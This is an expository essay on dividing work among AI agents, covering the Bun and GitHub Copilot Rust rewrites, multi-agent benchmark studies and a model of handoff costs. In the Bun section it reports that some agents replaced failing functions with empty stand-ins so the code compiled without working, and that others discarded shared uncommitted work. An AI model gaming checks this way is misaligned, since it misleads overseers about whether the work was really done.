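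Alan MacCormack, Baldwin and John Rusnak (2012) compared pairs of programs that do similar jobs, one written by a tightly organised company and the other by a loose open-source community. In every pair, the community's program was more modular. In the most extreme case, a change to one component could spread eight times as widely in the company's program as in the community's.

Such studies show that the structure of a product often matches the structure of the team that built it, but they can't show which came first. Conway thought that teams shape products, but a manager who already knows how a product divides may set up the teams to match. A match also doesn't prove that the product is better, and researchers have less to study from projects that collapsed. Settling the matter would take an experiment in which differently organised teams build the same thing. This would be very expensive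 with people, but a company could do it far more cheaply with AI agents by giving several groups the same job and changing only the interfaces. Whether findings about human organisations apply to copies of one AI model is a separate dispute.

### Sixty-four agents port Bun

Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. The compiler for another language, Rust, rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he moved 535,496 lines of code from Zig to Rust in 11 days, using up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time. Sumner works for Anthropic, which had bought Bun.

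The work was split differently at each stage.

| Stage | What one group of agents received | What showed whether it had succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | one of 1,448 files | reviewers compared it with the original |
| Compile | one crate, a unit that Rust compiles separately | the compiler reported no errors |
| Run | one of Bun's commands | the command ran without crashing |
| Test | one failing test file | the tests passed |

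Nobody had to design the boundaries for the first stage, because the files already existed and the new program was meant to keep the old architecture. An agent could look in the Zig code to see what another file would provide, even if nobody had translated that file yet.

The decisions about translation couldn't be confined to individual files, because the same questions came up everywhere, and agents that answered them differently would have written code that didn't fit together. Sumner therefore settled them first. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers into a guide. Rust also requires code to show how long each piece of memory stays valid. Agents traced this through the whole program, other agents reviewed their proposals, and the results went into a second shared file. The two files served as design rules.

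Sumner tried the process on three files before starting on the rest. A flaw in the guide that affected half the files would have a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent chance of appearing in such a trial. If it affected one file in a hundred, the chance would be only 3 per cent, and about 14 files would later have the problem. A small trial therefore takes little work and is likely to find widespread faults in an interface, but it will probably miss rare ones.

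Bun's tests were the standard for the finished program. The team had written them in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so the same tests could run against either version. On Linux, they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code after every test passed on every platform, with none skipped or deleted.

Several things went wrong where the agents had no interface. About two minutes into the full run, one agent set aside every uncommitted change in their shared folder, another brought changes back, and then a reset discarded work. The agents interfered with each other because they shared the folder, not because their files were connected. Giving each agent its own copy of the folder would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned the commands responsible and later spread the agents over four copies, with 16 on each.

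Dividing the code into crates caused much more work. Zig had compiled Bun as one unit, and Sumner wanted about 100 crates so that the Rust version would compile faster. The old program had interfaces only at its own boundaries, so there were none at the new boundaries between crates. Crates also can't depend on each other in a loop, but parts of the old code did. Agents had to work out and record where that code should go before others could move it, and removing the loops revealed about 16,000 compiler errors.

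When Sumner asked the agents to get all the crates to compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, so the code compiled without doing the work. An interface that specifies only what is visible from outside allows this. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify a workaround, and the problem stopped within hours.

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions (faults that the old version didn't have), or one for every 28,000 lines of the original. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` runs the code inside its brackets in every version of a program, while Rust's `debug_assert!` leaves that code out of the version users receive. In one place, the program needed that code to run, so part of Bun's automatic reloading worked for developers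 but broke for users.

Another regression occurred because one stage left a value for a later stage to fill in. The translated code set a block size to 64 temporarily, with a comment that a later phase would supply the real value. No later phase changed it to the correct size of 2,048, so large projects ran into a limit of about 270,000 file names, whereas the old version had allowed 8.4 million.

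### GitHub replaces one component at a time

GitHub had a similar job and organised it in almost the opposite way. Its Copilot runtime is the software that runs Copilot's AI agents and connects them to tools and models. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Stephen Toub (2026) gives a first-hand account of moving it from TypeScript to Rust, a rewrite he says "wasn't affordable before agents". The new version has more than 800,000 lines. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that coding agents wrote most of it in about 14.5 weeks, while Toub drove the project and colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other software.

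*The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team moved one component per pull request, a proposed set of changes that others can review before it joins the main code. Each went directly into the version everyone was using, and the team published 135 releases along the way. *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (InfoQ, 2026) counts 128 pull requests, averaging more than 6,000 lines each. The old and new parts communicated through N-API, an existing standard that lets JavaScript programs call code written in other languages.

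The agents shared the main code, so each new component could build on everything that had already moved. The old component defined what its replacement had to do, and automated tests and the rest of the product could soon show whether it did. Bun's agents had to wait much longer to find out whether their code worked. When they had translated all the files, Sumner wrote, "absolutely none of it worked yet".

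Sumner had decided against replacing Bun gradually, because the temporary code that joins old and new parts takes work and may never be removed. GitHub accepted those drawbacks to keep its product working. The two projects differ in too many ways to show which method is better. Both companies also sell the tools that did the work, so they would have had less reason to publish an account of a failed rewrite.

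Engineer's Codex argues that rewriting suits agents because the existing program acts as a specification, but adds that agents miss the old system's hidden behaviour. Bun's regressions fit that description. In each case, the agents could read the correct behaviour in the old code, but they had to recognise that an ordinary-looking line mattered.

### Starting from an empty repository

A new product has no old version to copy and no existing tests to pass. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Brekelmans, 2026) describes one that Brekelmans and a small team at Microsoft began in January 2026. Copilot Cowork carries out multi-step office tasks for a user. Agents wrote most of the code, and the product was available worldwide after about four and a half months. On one day in October, nine engineers merged 1,211 pull requests into its main code, or about 135 each.

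The engineers had to provide what Bun and GitHub had inherited, so they wrote detailed specifications and set the architecture and security boundaries. Automated checks and reviewing agents examined every change, while people concentrated on the riskier changes and on cases where the reviewers disagreed. The team also structured the code so that agents could work on it in parallel. The team hadn't planned this process in advance, and revised it every few weeks as the agents improved and parts of it stopped working.

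OpenAI started a product from an empty repository in late August 2025 and ended up with about a million lines of code, all written by agents. Its engineers saw their job as designing the environment, specifying what they wanted and building feedback for the agents. They divided the program into layers, set which layers could depend on which, and used automatic checks to reject code that broke these rules. Agents also had to convert incoming data into a known form at each boundary, but could choose which software library to use. This matches Parnas's idea that an interface should fix what other parts rely on and leave the rest to whoever writes the module.

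These rules keep the parts from getting tangled, but they can't establish whether the product should have a particular feature. Engineer's Codex considers new products harder for agents because people often discover what they want only by trying versions of it. An interface can then be wrong even if every module follows it, and the people who set it may find out only when they use the result. Microsoft's team already had a working program to copy when it later moved Copilot Cowork's runtime from Python to Rust while customers were using it.

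## Deciding whether to split: one agent against many at equal cost

The companies that rewrote large programs with teams of agents succeeded, but their accounts don't show whether one agent with the same computation would have done as well. Sixty-four agents can do 64 times as much thinking as one, so isolating the effect of splitting requires a comparison at a matched budget, where the single agent and the split system may use the same total computation.

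A proof about ideal reasoners gives reason to expect the single agent to win such a comparison. Experiments show where real models depart from that ideal.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing from a split

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, start from a result in information theory called the data processing inequality. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything the single agent can read, and *M* the messages that workers send to whoever gives the final answer. The workers produce *M* from *C*, so *M* can't contain anything about *Y* that wasn't already in *C*. In symbols,

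*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

where *I* is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

To prove this, one can add up what *C* and *M* together reveal about *Y* in two different orders:

*I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*)

The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows". Someone who knows *C* learns nothing more about *Y* from *M*, so the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right can't be negative, so dropping both terms gives the inequality.

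Suppose the September refund could belong to any of four March payments, two to each of two suppliers, and all four are equally likely. The full ledger identifies the payment, which provides 2 bits of information, since each bit halves the number of possibilities. If the March agent's note includes only the supplier, it provides 1 bit, and the September agent has to guess between two payments and will be wrong half the time. If the note lists the payment itself, the split loses nothing, but under these conditions splitting can't improve the result.

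Having less information doesn't necessarily mean making more mistakes, so Tran and Kiela add a second step. An agent that has *C* can write itself the same messages and answer from them using the best possible rule, so it can be wrong exactly as often as an agent that has only the messages and uses the same rule. It may also find a better rule that uses the rest of *C*. The lowest error rate achievable from *C* is therefore no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*.

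*On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) reaches the same conclusion for decisions. It models a network of agents that share a common context and pass messages, some of whom may also receive outside signals, such as a tool's output. If no agent receives a new signal, a single decision-maker who has the same information and uses it optimally does at least as well as the network. Anchan and Sen (2026) summarise the original version of this proof in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. Ao and colleagues also calculated how much the network loses by communicating. If we score a prediction by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the loss is the information about the answer that the messages left out. For the refund, that is 1 bit, or 0.693 nats.

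### Two premises

The first premise is that the single agent uses its context perfectly. The proof compares the best possible predictors without limiting how much they compute, so it doesn't account for a thinking budget. The total of 12,000 payments contains no information that the payments don't. But an agent that makes mistakes when adding 12,000 numbers is better off receiving the total, and twelve workers who each add 1,000 may well get it right more often than one worker adding all 12,000. Context degradation can also make a short message more useful to a model than the text it came from.

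The second premise is that the extra agents gather no new information. A worker that opens a contract the single agent never reads can report something new, but this isn't an argument for splitting, because the single agent could have opened the contract too.

A later version of Ao and colleagues' paper has a convenient way to separate the two premises. It writes an agent's chance of failure as

*V*(*H*) + *e*(*H*)

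where *H* is the information the agent has, *V*(*H*) is the lowest failure rate anyone could achieve with that information, and *e*(*H*) is the additional failure from using it badly. More thinking can reduce only *e*(*H*), while reducing *V*(*H*) takes new information.

Ao and colleagues tried this on eight scheduling problems, in which a planner received short reports about which outside providers were available. The planner got five right, and so did a reviewer with the same reports. A reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right, after 2.25 extra reads on average. Eight problems is a small test, but the researchers could calculate the best decision for each set of reports, and the planner had already made it every time, so the first reviewer could not improve on it.

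Splitting a task tends to raise *V*, because each worker has less information, and it may lower *e*, because each worker has less to deal with. Splitting helps if *e* falls by more than *V* rises. The proof covers the case in which *e* starts at zero, and experiments are needed to find out how far real models are from that case.

### A test with equal thinking budgets

Tran and Kiela tested their argument on multi-hop questions, which require several facts in succession, such as the birthplace of the founder of the company that made a certain car. They used a set called FRAMES and the four-step questions from another called MuSiQue. The models were Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Each system had a cap on thinking tokens, the word fragments that a model produces while reasoning, not counting the question and the final answer. The multi-agent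 systems had to share the same cap among their workers. There were five designs:

- Sequential: a planner divides the question into ordered steps, and a different worker does each.
- Subtask-parallel: a planner divides it into roughly independent parts, and workers do them at the same time.
- Parallel-roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the whole question.
- Debate: two workers answer the whole question and then criticise each other.
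- Ensemble: several workers answer the whole question and a judge picks one answer.

Only the sequential and subtask-parallel designs split the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four models and both question sets.

| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential | Subtask-parallel | Parallel-roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
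| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

At budgets of 500 tokens or more, the single agent has the best average score. With large budgets, the designs that give every worker the whole question nearly match it, while those that split the question score about three or four points lower. Some individual results differ from these averages. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, debate did better than the single agent, for example by 47.0 to 41.9 per cent at 5,000 tokens, although the confidence intervals overlapped.

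With a budget of 100 tokens, most of the multi-agent designs beat the single agent. Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for useful reasoning in either kind of system. The advantage also comes mostly from Gemini, where the sequential design led by about 13 points, compared with two for the other models. Several calls to Gemini produce more visible thinking than a single call with the same requested budget, so the budgets may not have been equal.

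With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent correctly answered 124 of 1,175 MuSiQue questions that the sequential system got wrong, and the sequential system correctly answered 72 that the single agent got wrong. The sequential system considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, which sometimes turned up an answer that the single agent had missed. But on 23 of those 124 questions, its workers wrote down the correct answer and the system then gave a different one. The single agent also wrote down the correct answer and then gave a different one on nine of the 72 it got wrong.

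Tran and Kiela also deliberately damaged the context, using Qwen3 and a budget of 1,000 tokens. When they replaced 30 per cent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead. At 50 per cent the two systems were closer, and at 70 per cent the sequential system was clearly better. Masking tokens had a similar effect. Deleting them did not, since the single agent was slightly ahead again at the heaviest level of deletion. When they added irrelevant sentences, the single agent stayed ahead at every level.

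Both systems worked from the damaged text, so an ideal single agent would have done at least as well as any team. The reversal must therefore come from how Qwen3 used that text. Random damage is a poor imitation of a long job, where the text is intact but there is too much of it. These questions are short and never require a single agent to carry much context, so they are the kind of task on which one would expect it to do best.

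### Gains that grow with depth

However, Tang, Liang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Importance of Task Complexity in Evaluating LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the advantage of a multi-agent system over a single agent grows without limit as the number of steps in a task increases, which seems to favor splitting.

Anchan and Sen restate the model behind the theorem. A task has *d* steps, and an agent gets each step right with probability σ. A single agent therefore completes the task with probability σ*ᵈ*. In the multi-agent system, *N* agents all answer every step independently. If at least one of them is right, a selector picks the correct answer with probability *r*. The system then completes the task with probability

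[*r*(1 − (1 − σ)*ᴺ*)]*ᵈ*

Suppose there are three agents, each right 90 per cent of the time, and a selector that is right 99 per cent of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability 0.99 × (1 − 0.1³) ≈ 0.989. Over ten steps, the system succeeds 90 per cent of the time and the single agent 35 per cent. Over 50 steps, the figures are 58 per cent and 0.5 per cent.

But the agents in this model don't split the task. All three answer every step, and none hands work to another. Their advantage comes from having three attempts at each step, which cost three times as much. The same formula would apply to a single agent that answered each step three times and used the same selector. The model also leaves out context degradation, which is the main reason to give a long task to several workers. And copies of one language model often make the same mistake, so their answers aren't independent.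 The theorem is a good argument for repeating and checking steps in a long task if the budget allows, but it doesn't show whether different workers should do different steps.

### When more agents helped and when they hurt

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared one agent with several on tasks that require acting and responding to what happens. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and design, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. Every design had the same prompts, tools and computing budget.

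In the independent design, workers never communicate and an aggregator joins their outputs without checking them. In the centralised design, an orchestrator assigns work and reviews the results. In the decentralised design, workers discuss the task among themselves. The hybrid design has an orchestrator and some discussion between workers. The changes in the table are relative to the single agent's success rate, so the first row shows a rise from 34.9 to 63.1 per cent.

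| Benchmark | Type of work | Single agent's success | Best multi-agent design | Worst multi-agent design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| WorkBench | office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
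| Terminal-Bench | command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | making objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

In the financial tasks, one agent could read a company's filings while a second followed the news about regulation and a third looked at operations. A single agent had to do these one after another and made little progress on any of them. PlanCraft tasks have no comparable parts to divide. To make a diorite wall, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the diorite into place and crafts the wall. The centralised system assigned one agent to research the recipe, which takes a single lookup, and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see.

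At a matched budget, coordination between agents leaves fewer tokens for the task. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, and the hybrid system took 44.3. With a fixed total of about 4,800 reasoning tokens, the single agent has around 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid system has around 110.

Kim and colleagues then fitted a formula with 20 parameters to predict how well each combination would do. It explained about 37 per cent of the variation among combinations it hadn't been fitted to, and it identified the best design for 87 per cent of them, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. Those combinations came from the same six benchmarks, though, and the researchers acknowledge that success rates are hard to predict on a benchmark left out of the fitting entirely.

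The formula also suggests a rule of thumb that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This held for 94 per cent of the pairs of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the single agent was above 45 per cent on both WorkBench and PlanCraft, and the best team did slightly better than the single agent on WorkBench and more than a third worse on PlanCraft. The threshold also depends on a term in the formula that was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues allowed for having only six benchmarks. A planner can learn more by asking whether the task can be divided into separate parts, which immediately distinguishes Finance Agent from PlanCraft.

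### An expert's split and six automatic ones

Several research groups have tried to automate the search for the right split by building frameworks that design a multi-agent system for a given task. In *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage*, Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six of these frameworks against a single model that answers each question five times and takes the most common answer. The single model did better on most of the benchmarks, often at less than a tenth of the cost. The frameworks helped noticeably only on very hard maths questions, and only with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

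The benchmarks may not have been suited to splitting, so the researchers built one that was. Each problem contains 30 days of share prices for several companies and a list of investors' trades. The model must work out on which days each investor could have reached a target profit, and then which investor got there first or last. The investors don't affect each other, and most of the price table is irrelevant to any one of them.

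The researchers also designed a split for this task themselves. One agent turned the problem into a structured list. For each investor, a second agent extracted the relevant prices and a third did the calculations. An ordinary computer program ran these agents in parallel and compared their results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Five answers and a vote | Expert-designed split |
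|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.0 | 96.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1 | 36.1 |
| GPT-4o | 22.1 | 22.6 |

Splitting the task cut GPT-5's loss from 0.562 nats to 0.036. Anchan and Sen report that the single-agent run cost 478 dollars and the split run 555, only 16 per cent more. The single agent already had all the information in its context, so its failures came from using that information badly, and the split removed most of them. GPT-4o gained almost nothing because it kept making retrieval and calculation errors even with the shorter contexts of the small pieces.

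This is the best evidence so far that a split can beat a single agent at nearly equal cost, but part of the gain may have come from the program that coordinated the split system's agents and picked the winner. The single agent had no such program and had to do everything in words. A third run, with one agent and the same program, would show how much the program contributed. The researchers had also created the task themselves, so they knew exactly where to divide it.

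The automatic frameworks gained little on the same task. Their three statistically significant improvements were between 4.3 and 6.6 percentage points, at roughly two to five times the cost. Jwalapuram and colleagues examined the systems these frameworks had built and often found no division of labour. Half of the 14 final designs from one framework ran the same prompt three times and combined the answers. In another framework, agents using GPT-5 agreed immediately in more than 90 per cent of cases. These systems added the cost of coordination but produced repeated answers, so their poor results are not evidence against splitting. They do show that a system described as multi-agent may not divide the work.

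### How to run a fair comparison

Most of the models in these tests are now old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3 from 2025. None of the three main comparisons centered on models from late 2026, and it's unclear how newer models would change the results. A better model leaves less for a team to improve, and when Tran and Kiela ran a series of Gemini versions with unlimited thinking, the single agent usually stayed slightly ahead. But GPT-5 made far better use of the expert's split than GPT-4o did. The company with the ledger should therefore run its own comparison with the model it plans to use.

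1. Give both systems the same information and tools. If the monthly agents can open invoices or run a program that adds up columns, the single agent needs to be able to as well.

2. Decide what counts as cost, and count all of it, including planning, handoff notes, checks and failed attempts. In a ledger test by Anchan and Sen, both systems had the same allowance for each transaction, but the notes came on top. With 20 transactions, the split system generated twice as many tokens as the single agent. With 100, they generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much, because it reread its growing context at every step. A cap is also different from actual use. Under the same cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash used about half as many as a single agent as it did in the sequential design.

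3. Let the single agent spend its budget well. It could answer several times and take a vote, as in Jwalapuram and colleagues' baseline. The prompt matters too. When Tran and Kiela told Gemini 2.5 Flash to consider different interpretations of the question before answering, its score on MuSiQue rose from 33.4 to 36.9 per cent at 2,000 tokens. That is about as large as the gap between many of the designs.

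4. Define failure before the first run. Anchan and Sen put about 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text in front of short arithmetic problems. A small model then got 6 per cent of the answers wrong, hardly more than without the extra text. But it left out the answer line they had asked for 25.5 per cent of the time. Someone who marks only the arithmetic would conclude that a long context is harmless, while someone whose software needs the answer line would want to split the task.

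5. Run both systems on the same tasks, and on enough of them. Tran and Kiela's 124 wins against 72 are very unlikely to be chance, since the difference of 52 is 3.7 times its standard error (√196 = 14). With a tenth as many questions and the same proportions, it would have been only 1.2 times its standard error, and nobody could have told which system was better.

It helps to include some tasks whose best possible score is known. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) uses invented cases for this purpose. In one, three agents each see a private sensor reading about a machine, and each reading is correct 70 per cent of the time. Someone who had all three readings and went with the majority would be right 78.4 per cent of the time, if we ignore an inspection result that all three agents share and assume that the machine's two states are equally likely and the sensors err independently.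 A team that scores 75 per cent has therefore lost 3.4 points somewhere between the readings and the answer. If a single agent with all three readings also scores 75 per cent, the messages between agents probably didn't cause the loss.

A comparison at equal cost leaves out time. Up to 64 agents ported Bun in 11 days, and one agent working through the same tokens at the same speed could have needed almost two years. A company with a deadline may reasonably split the work even if a single agent would have done slightly better for the same money.

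## Choosing how much work each agent gets

A company that finds splitting its ledger works better than giving the whole job to one agent must still decide whether to give each agent a month, a week or a single payment. Shorter pieces keep each agent's context small but require more handoffs. Anchan and Sen modeled this trade-off and tested the model on artificial ledgers.

### What a handoff has to earn back

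In the model, a task is a chain of steps that all have to succeed, and each step is one call to a language model. A step's loss in nats rises with the amount of text in the agent's context, and the line that shows how fast it rises is the context degradation curve. In the simplest case the line is straight:

*g*(*c*) = *g*₀ + λ*c*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *L* | number of steps in the task (not a loss) | varies |
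| *c* | tokens in the agent's context | varies |
| *g*(*c*) | loss of one step with *c* tokens in context | varies |
| *g*₀ | loss of one step with an empty context | 0.002 nats |
| λ | extra loss per step for each token in context | 0.000005 nats |
| *c*₀ | length of the task's instructions | 1,000 tokens |
| *k* | tokens that each step adds to the context | 400 |
| *s* | length of a handoff note | 300 tokens |
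| *h* | handoff loss, apart from any effect of context length | 0.02 nats |
| *m* | piece size, in steps per agent | varies |

The values describe an imaginary ledger with one transaction per step. Anchan and Sen picked them because they seemed plausible. A fresh agent would fail on about 1 per cent of transactions. If a single agent worked through the whole ledger, its failure rate would rise to 5 per cent by the 22nd transaction and 19 per cent by the hundredth.

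If an agent hands over after *m* steps, the next agent reads a note of *s* tokens instead of the *km* tokens those steps produced, which saves λ(*km* − *s*) on every remaining step. In a ledger of eight transactions, a handoff halfway saves 0.0065 nats on each of the last four, or 0.026 in total. The handoff itself loses 0.02 nats, so it is barely worthwhile. In a ledger of seven, the best handoff saves 0.0195 nats, which is less than it loses, so one agent should do the whole ledger.

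Anchan and Sen worked out the crossover for the finest split, in which every step gets a new agent. At step *t*, the single agent carries *k*(*t* − 1) tokens from earlier steps, while a fresh agent carries only its note. The single agent therefore loses an extra λ(*k*(*t* − 1) − *s*). Adding this up from step 2 to step *L*, and subtracting *h* for each of the *L* − 1 handoffs, gives the advantage of splitting:

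(*L* − 1)(λ*kL*/2 − λ*s* − *h*)

This is positive when

*L* > 2(*h* + λ*s*)/(λ*k*)

In the example, the right-hand side is 2 × (0.02 + 0.0015)/0.002 = 21.5, so a chain of single-step agents is better from 22 transactions onward. The crossover comes much later than eight because this split includes a handoff after every step, even the early ones, when there is hardly any context to drop.

If the curve is flat, λ is zero and a fresh context has no benefit. Splitting 22 transactions among 22 agents then adds 21 × 0.02 = 0.42 nats of loss, which cuts the chance of success by about a third. One agent should do everything, however long the task, which matches the proofs about ideal reasoners.

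When a curve rises and then levels off, splitting may or may not help. In one of Anchan and Sen's examples, a fresh start saves at most 0.163 nats on an agent's first step, but a handoff loses 0.204, so giving each agent one step never helps. An agent that does two steps saves 0.31 nats for the same handoff, so giving each agent two steps does help once the task is long enough. The loss from a handoff should be compared with everything an agent saves before its own context fills up again.

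A single agent that clears its context and continues from its own notes has the same savings and handoff losses as several agents splitting the work. The model is therefore about how often to start with a fresh context.

### The best piece size

For a long task, two parts of the loss per step depend on the piece size. The context that builds up within a piece costs about λ*km*/2, and each step's share of a handoff costs *h*/*m*. The first grows with *m* and the second shrinks. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so the best piece size is

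*m* = √(2*h*/(λ*k*))

In the example, √(0.04/0.002) ≈ 4.5, so each agent should do four or five transactions. The table shows the model's results for a ledger of 100 transactions.

| Transactions per agent | Handoffs | Loss from handoffs (nats) | Loss from the steps (nats) | Chance that everything is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 1.98 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 49 | 0.98 | 1.15 | 12% |
| 5 | 19 | 0.38 | 1.44 | 16% |
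| 10 | 9 | 0.18 | 1.94 | 12% |
| 20 | 4 | 0.08 | 2.92 | 5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.80 | 0.002% |

The best split is thousands of times more likely to succeed than the single agent, but it still fails five times out of six. Choosing the piece size well can't make up for agents that get 1 per cent of their steps wrong even with a short context.

The best piece size grows with the square root of the handoff loss, so a handoff loss four times as high only doubles it. Making pieces twice or half the best size adds a quarter to the part of the loss that depends on piece size. A company therefore needs only rough estimates of *h* and λ, but it does need to measure them on its own task.

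The formula assumes that the handoff loss is the same for every piece size and at every boundary. Longer pieces may well need better notes, because more of the later work relies on them. The handoff loss is also much smaller for a supplier's account that is fully paid than for one in the middle of a dispute.

Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When to Use Subagents*, looked for such boundaries while the agents were working. Their system considers starting a new agent only when a step's result seems to matter to a single later step and nothing else connects the two sides. They compared it with a single agent and three other multi-agent systems, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna. On everyday office-style tasks, it raised the score from 53.6 to 71.8 with DeepSeek and from 62.3 to 74.4 with GPT. On command-line tasks, where the steps depend closely on each other, it scored one or two points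 below the single agent, while the other three systems scored four to nine points below. Allowing more agents or more levels of delegation did not reliably help.

### A test on real agents

Anchan and Sen then measured the curve and the handoff loss for gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model set to low reasoning effort, and used them to predict how often each system would succeed. Each ledger started with a balance of 50,000 and mixed deposits, withdrawals, percentage fees, holds on money, releases of holds and reversals of earlier transactions. A release or reversal came three to twelve steps after the transaction it referred to and gave only that transaction's identifier, so the agent had to find the amount in its context or its note.

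The single agent processed each ledger in one conversation. In the split system, each agent processed five transactions and then wrote a note for the next agent. Both systems worked on the same 100 ledgers at each of three lengths: 20, 50 and 100 transactions.

The curve comes from the single agent's 17,000 steps. Anchan and Sen left out the fees because each fee is a percentage of the balance, so any earlier mistake makes the fee wrong even if the agent calculates it correctly. These are seven of their twelve ranges of context length.

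| Tokens in context | Steps that failed, excluding fees |
|---|---|
| under 2,000 | 2.1% |
| 4,000–6,000 | 4.9% |
| 8,000–10,000 | 6.6% |
| 13,000–16,000 | 12.9% |
| 20,000–25,000 | 22.7% |
| 30,000–36,000 | 54.8% |
| 36,000–45,000 | 68.2% |

Some of the rise in failures came from the limit of 512 tokens per step. The agent reasoned at greater length as its context grew, and 5.1 per cent of its calls ran out of tokens. Excluding those calls, it still failed on 59.9 per cent of steps in the last range. Earlier mistakes may also have contributed to the rise, since they remain in the agent's context when it takes the next step.

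To measure the handoff loss, Anchan and Sen used another 100 ledgers. An agent did the first twelve transactions, then continued with the next five in the same conversation. A fresh agent also did those five, working from a note. The agent that continued failed on 5.2 per cent of steps, while the fresh agent, with notes averaging 183 tokens, failed on 2.0 per cent.

That apparent handoff gain includes the benefit of a shorter context, which *h* is meant to leave out. The fresh agent had about 1,600 tokens in context, against 6,200 for the agent that continued. On average, 4.41 of the five steps counted. Those steps lose 0.235 nats at a failure rate of 5.2 per cent and 0.089 at 2.0 per cent, so starting from the note saved 0.146. According to the curve, the shorter context alone should have saved 0.172, so the note caused a loss of 0.026. One note in 100 also failed to carry the balance forward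 correctly, which adds 0.010 and brings *h* to 0.036. With shorter notes of 137 tokens, *h* was 0.077, and with longer ones of 255 tokens it was 0.015.

With *h* at 0.036 and the slope of the curve for short contexts, the best piece size is 4.8 transactions. Anchan and Sen had chosen five before they measured anything. In the next table, a ledger counts as a success if every step except the fees was right and every note carried the balance forward. In the last two columns, only the final balance has to be exactly right.

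| Transactions | Single agent: predicted | Single agent: observed | Split: predicted | Split: observed | Right final balance: single | Right final balance: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The split system did better than the single agent at every length, as the model predicted, and its success rate was always within nine percentage points of the prediction. These results are a better test of the model than the single agent's, because the curve came from the single agent's runs. However, Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis only after all the runs had finished.

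The experiment did not test the crossover, the ledger length above which splitting the work beats using a single agent. The model's estimate was ten transactions, with an uncertainty range of six to 27, but the shortest ledgers tested had 20. Finding out whether a single agent does better on short ledgers would require testing some with perhaps five to 15 transactions.

The handoff loss is also very uncertain. Its 95 per cent interval runs from −0.10 to 0.18 nats, which is consistent with no loss, or even with the notes helping. The best piece size would be about 11 transactions if the loss were 0.18 nats, and one transaction if it were zero. The split system also had extra tokens for its notes.

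The task was also well suited to handoff notes. Anchan and Sen told each agent to list the balance, all open holds and the last twelve transactions. Since no reversal reached back more than twelve steps, a complete note contained everything the next agent could need. The measured loss therefore comes mostly from agents writing or reading notes badly. The company's refunds can reach back any number of steps, so its handoff loss would probably be much higher, and the best piece size would be correspondingly larger.

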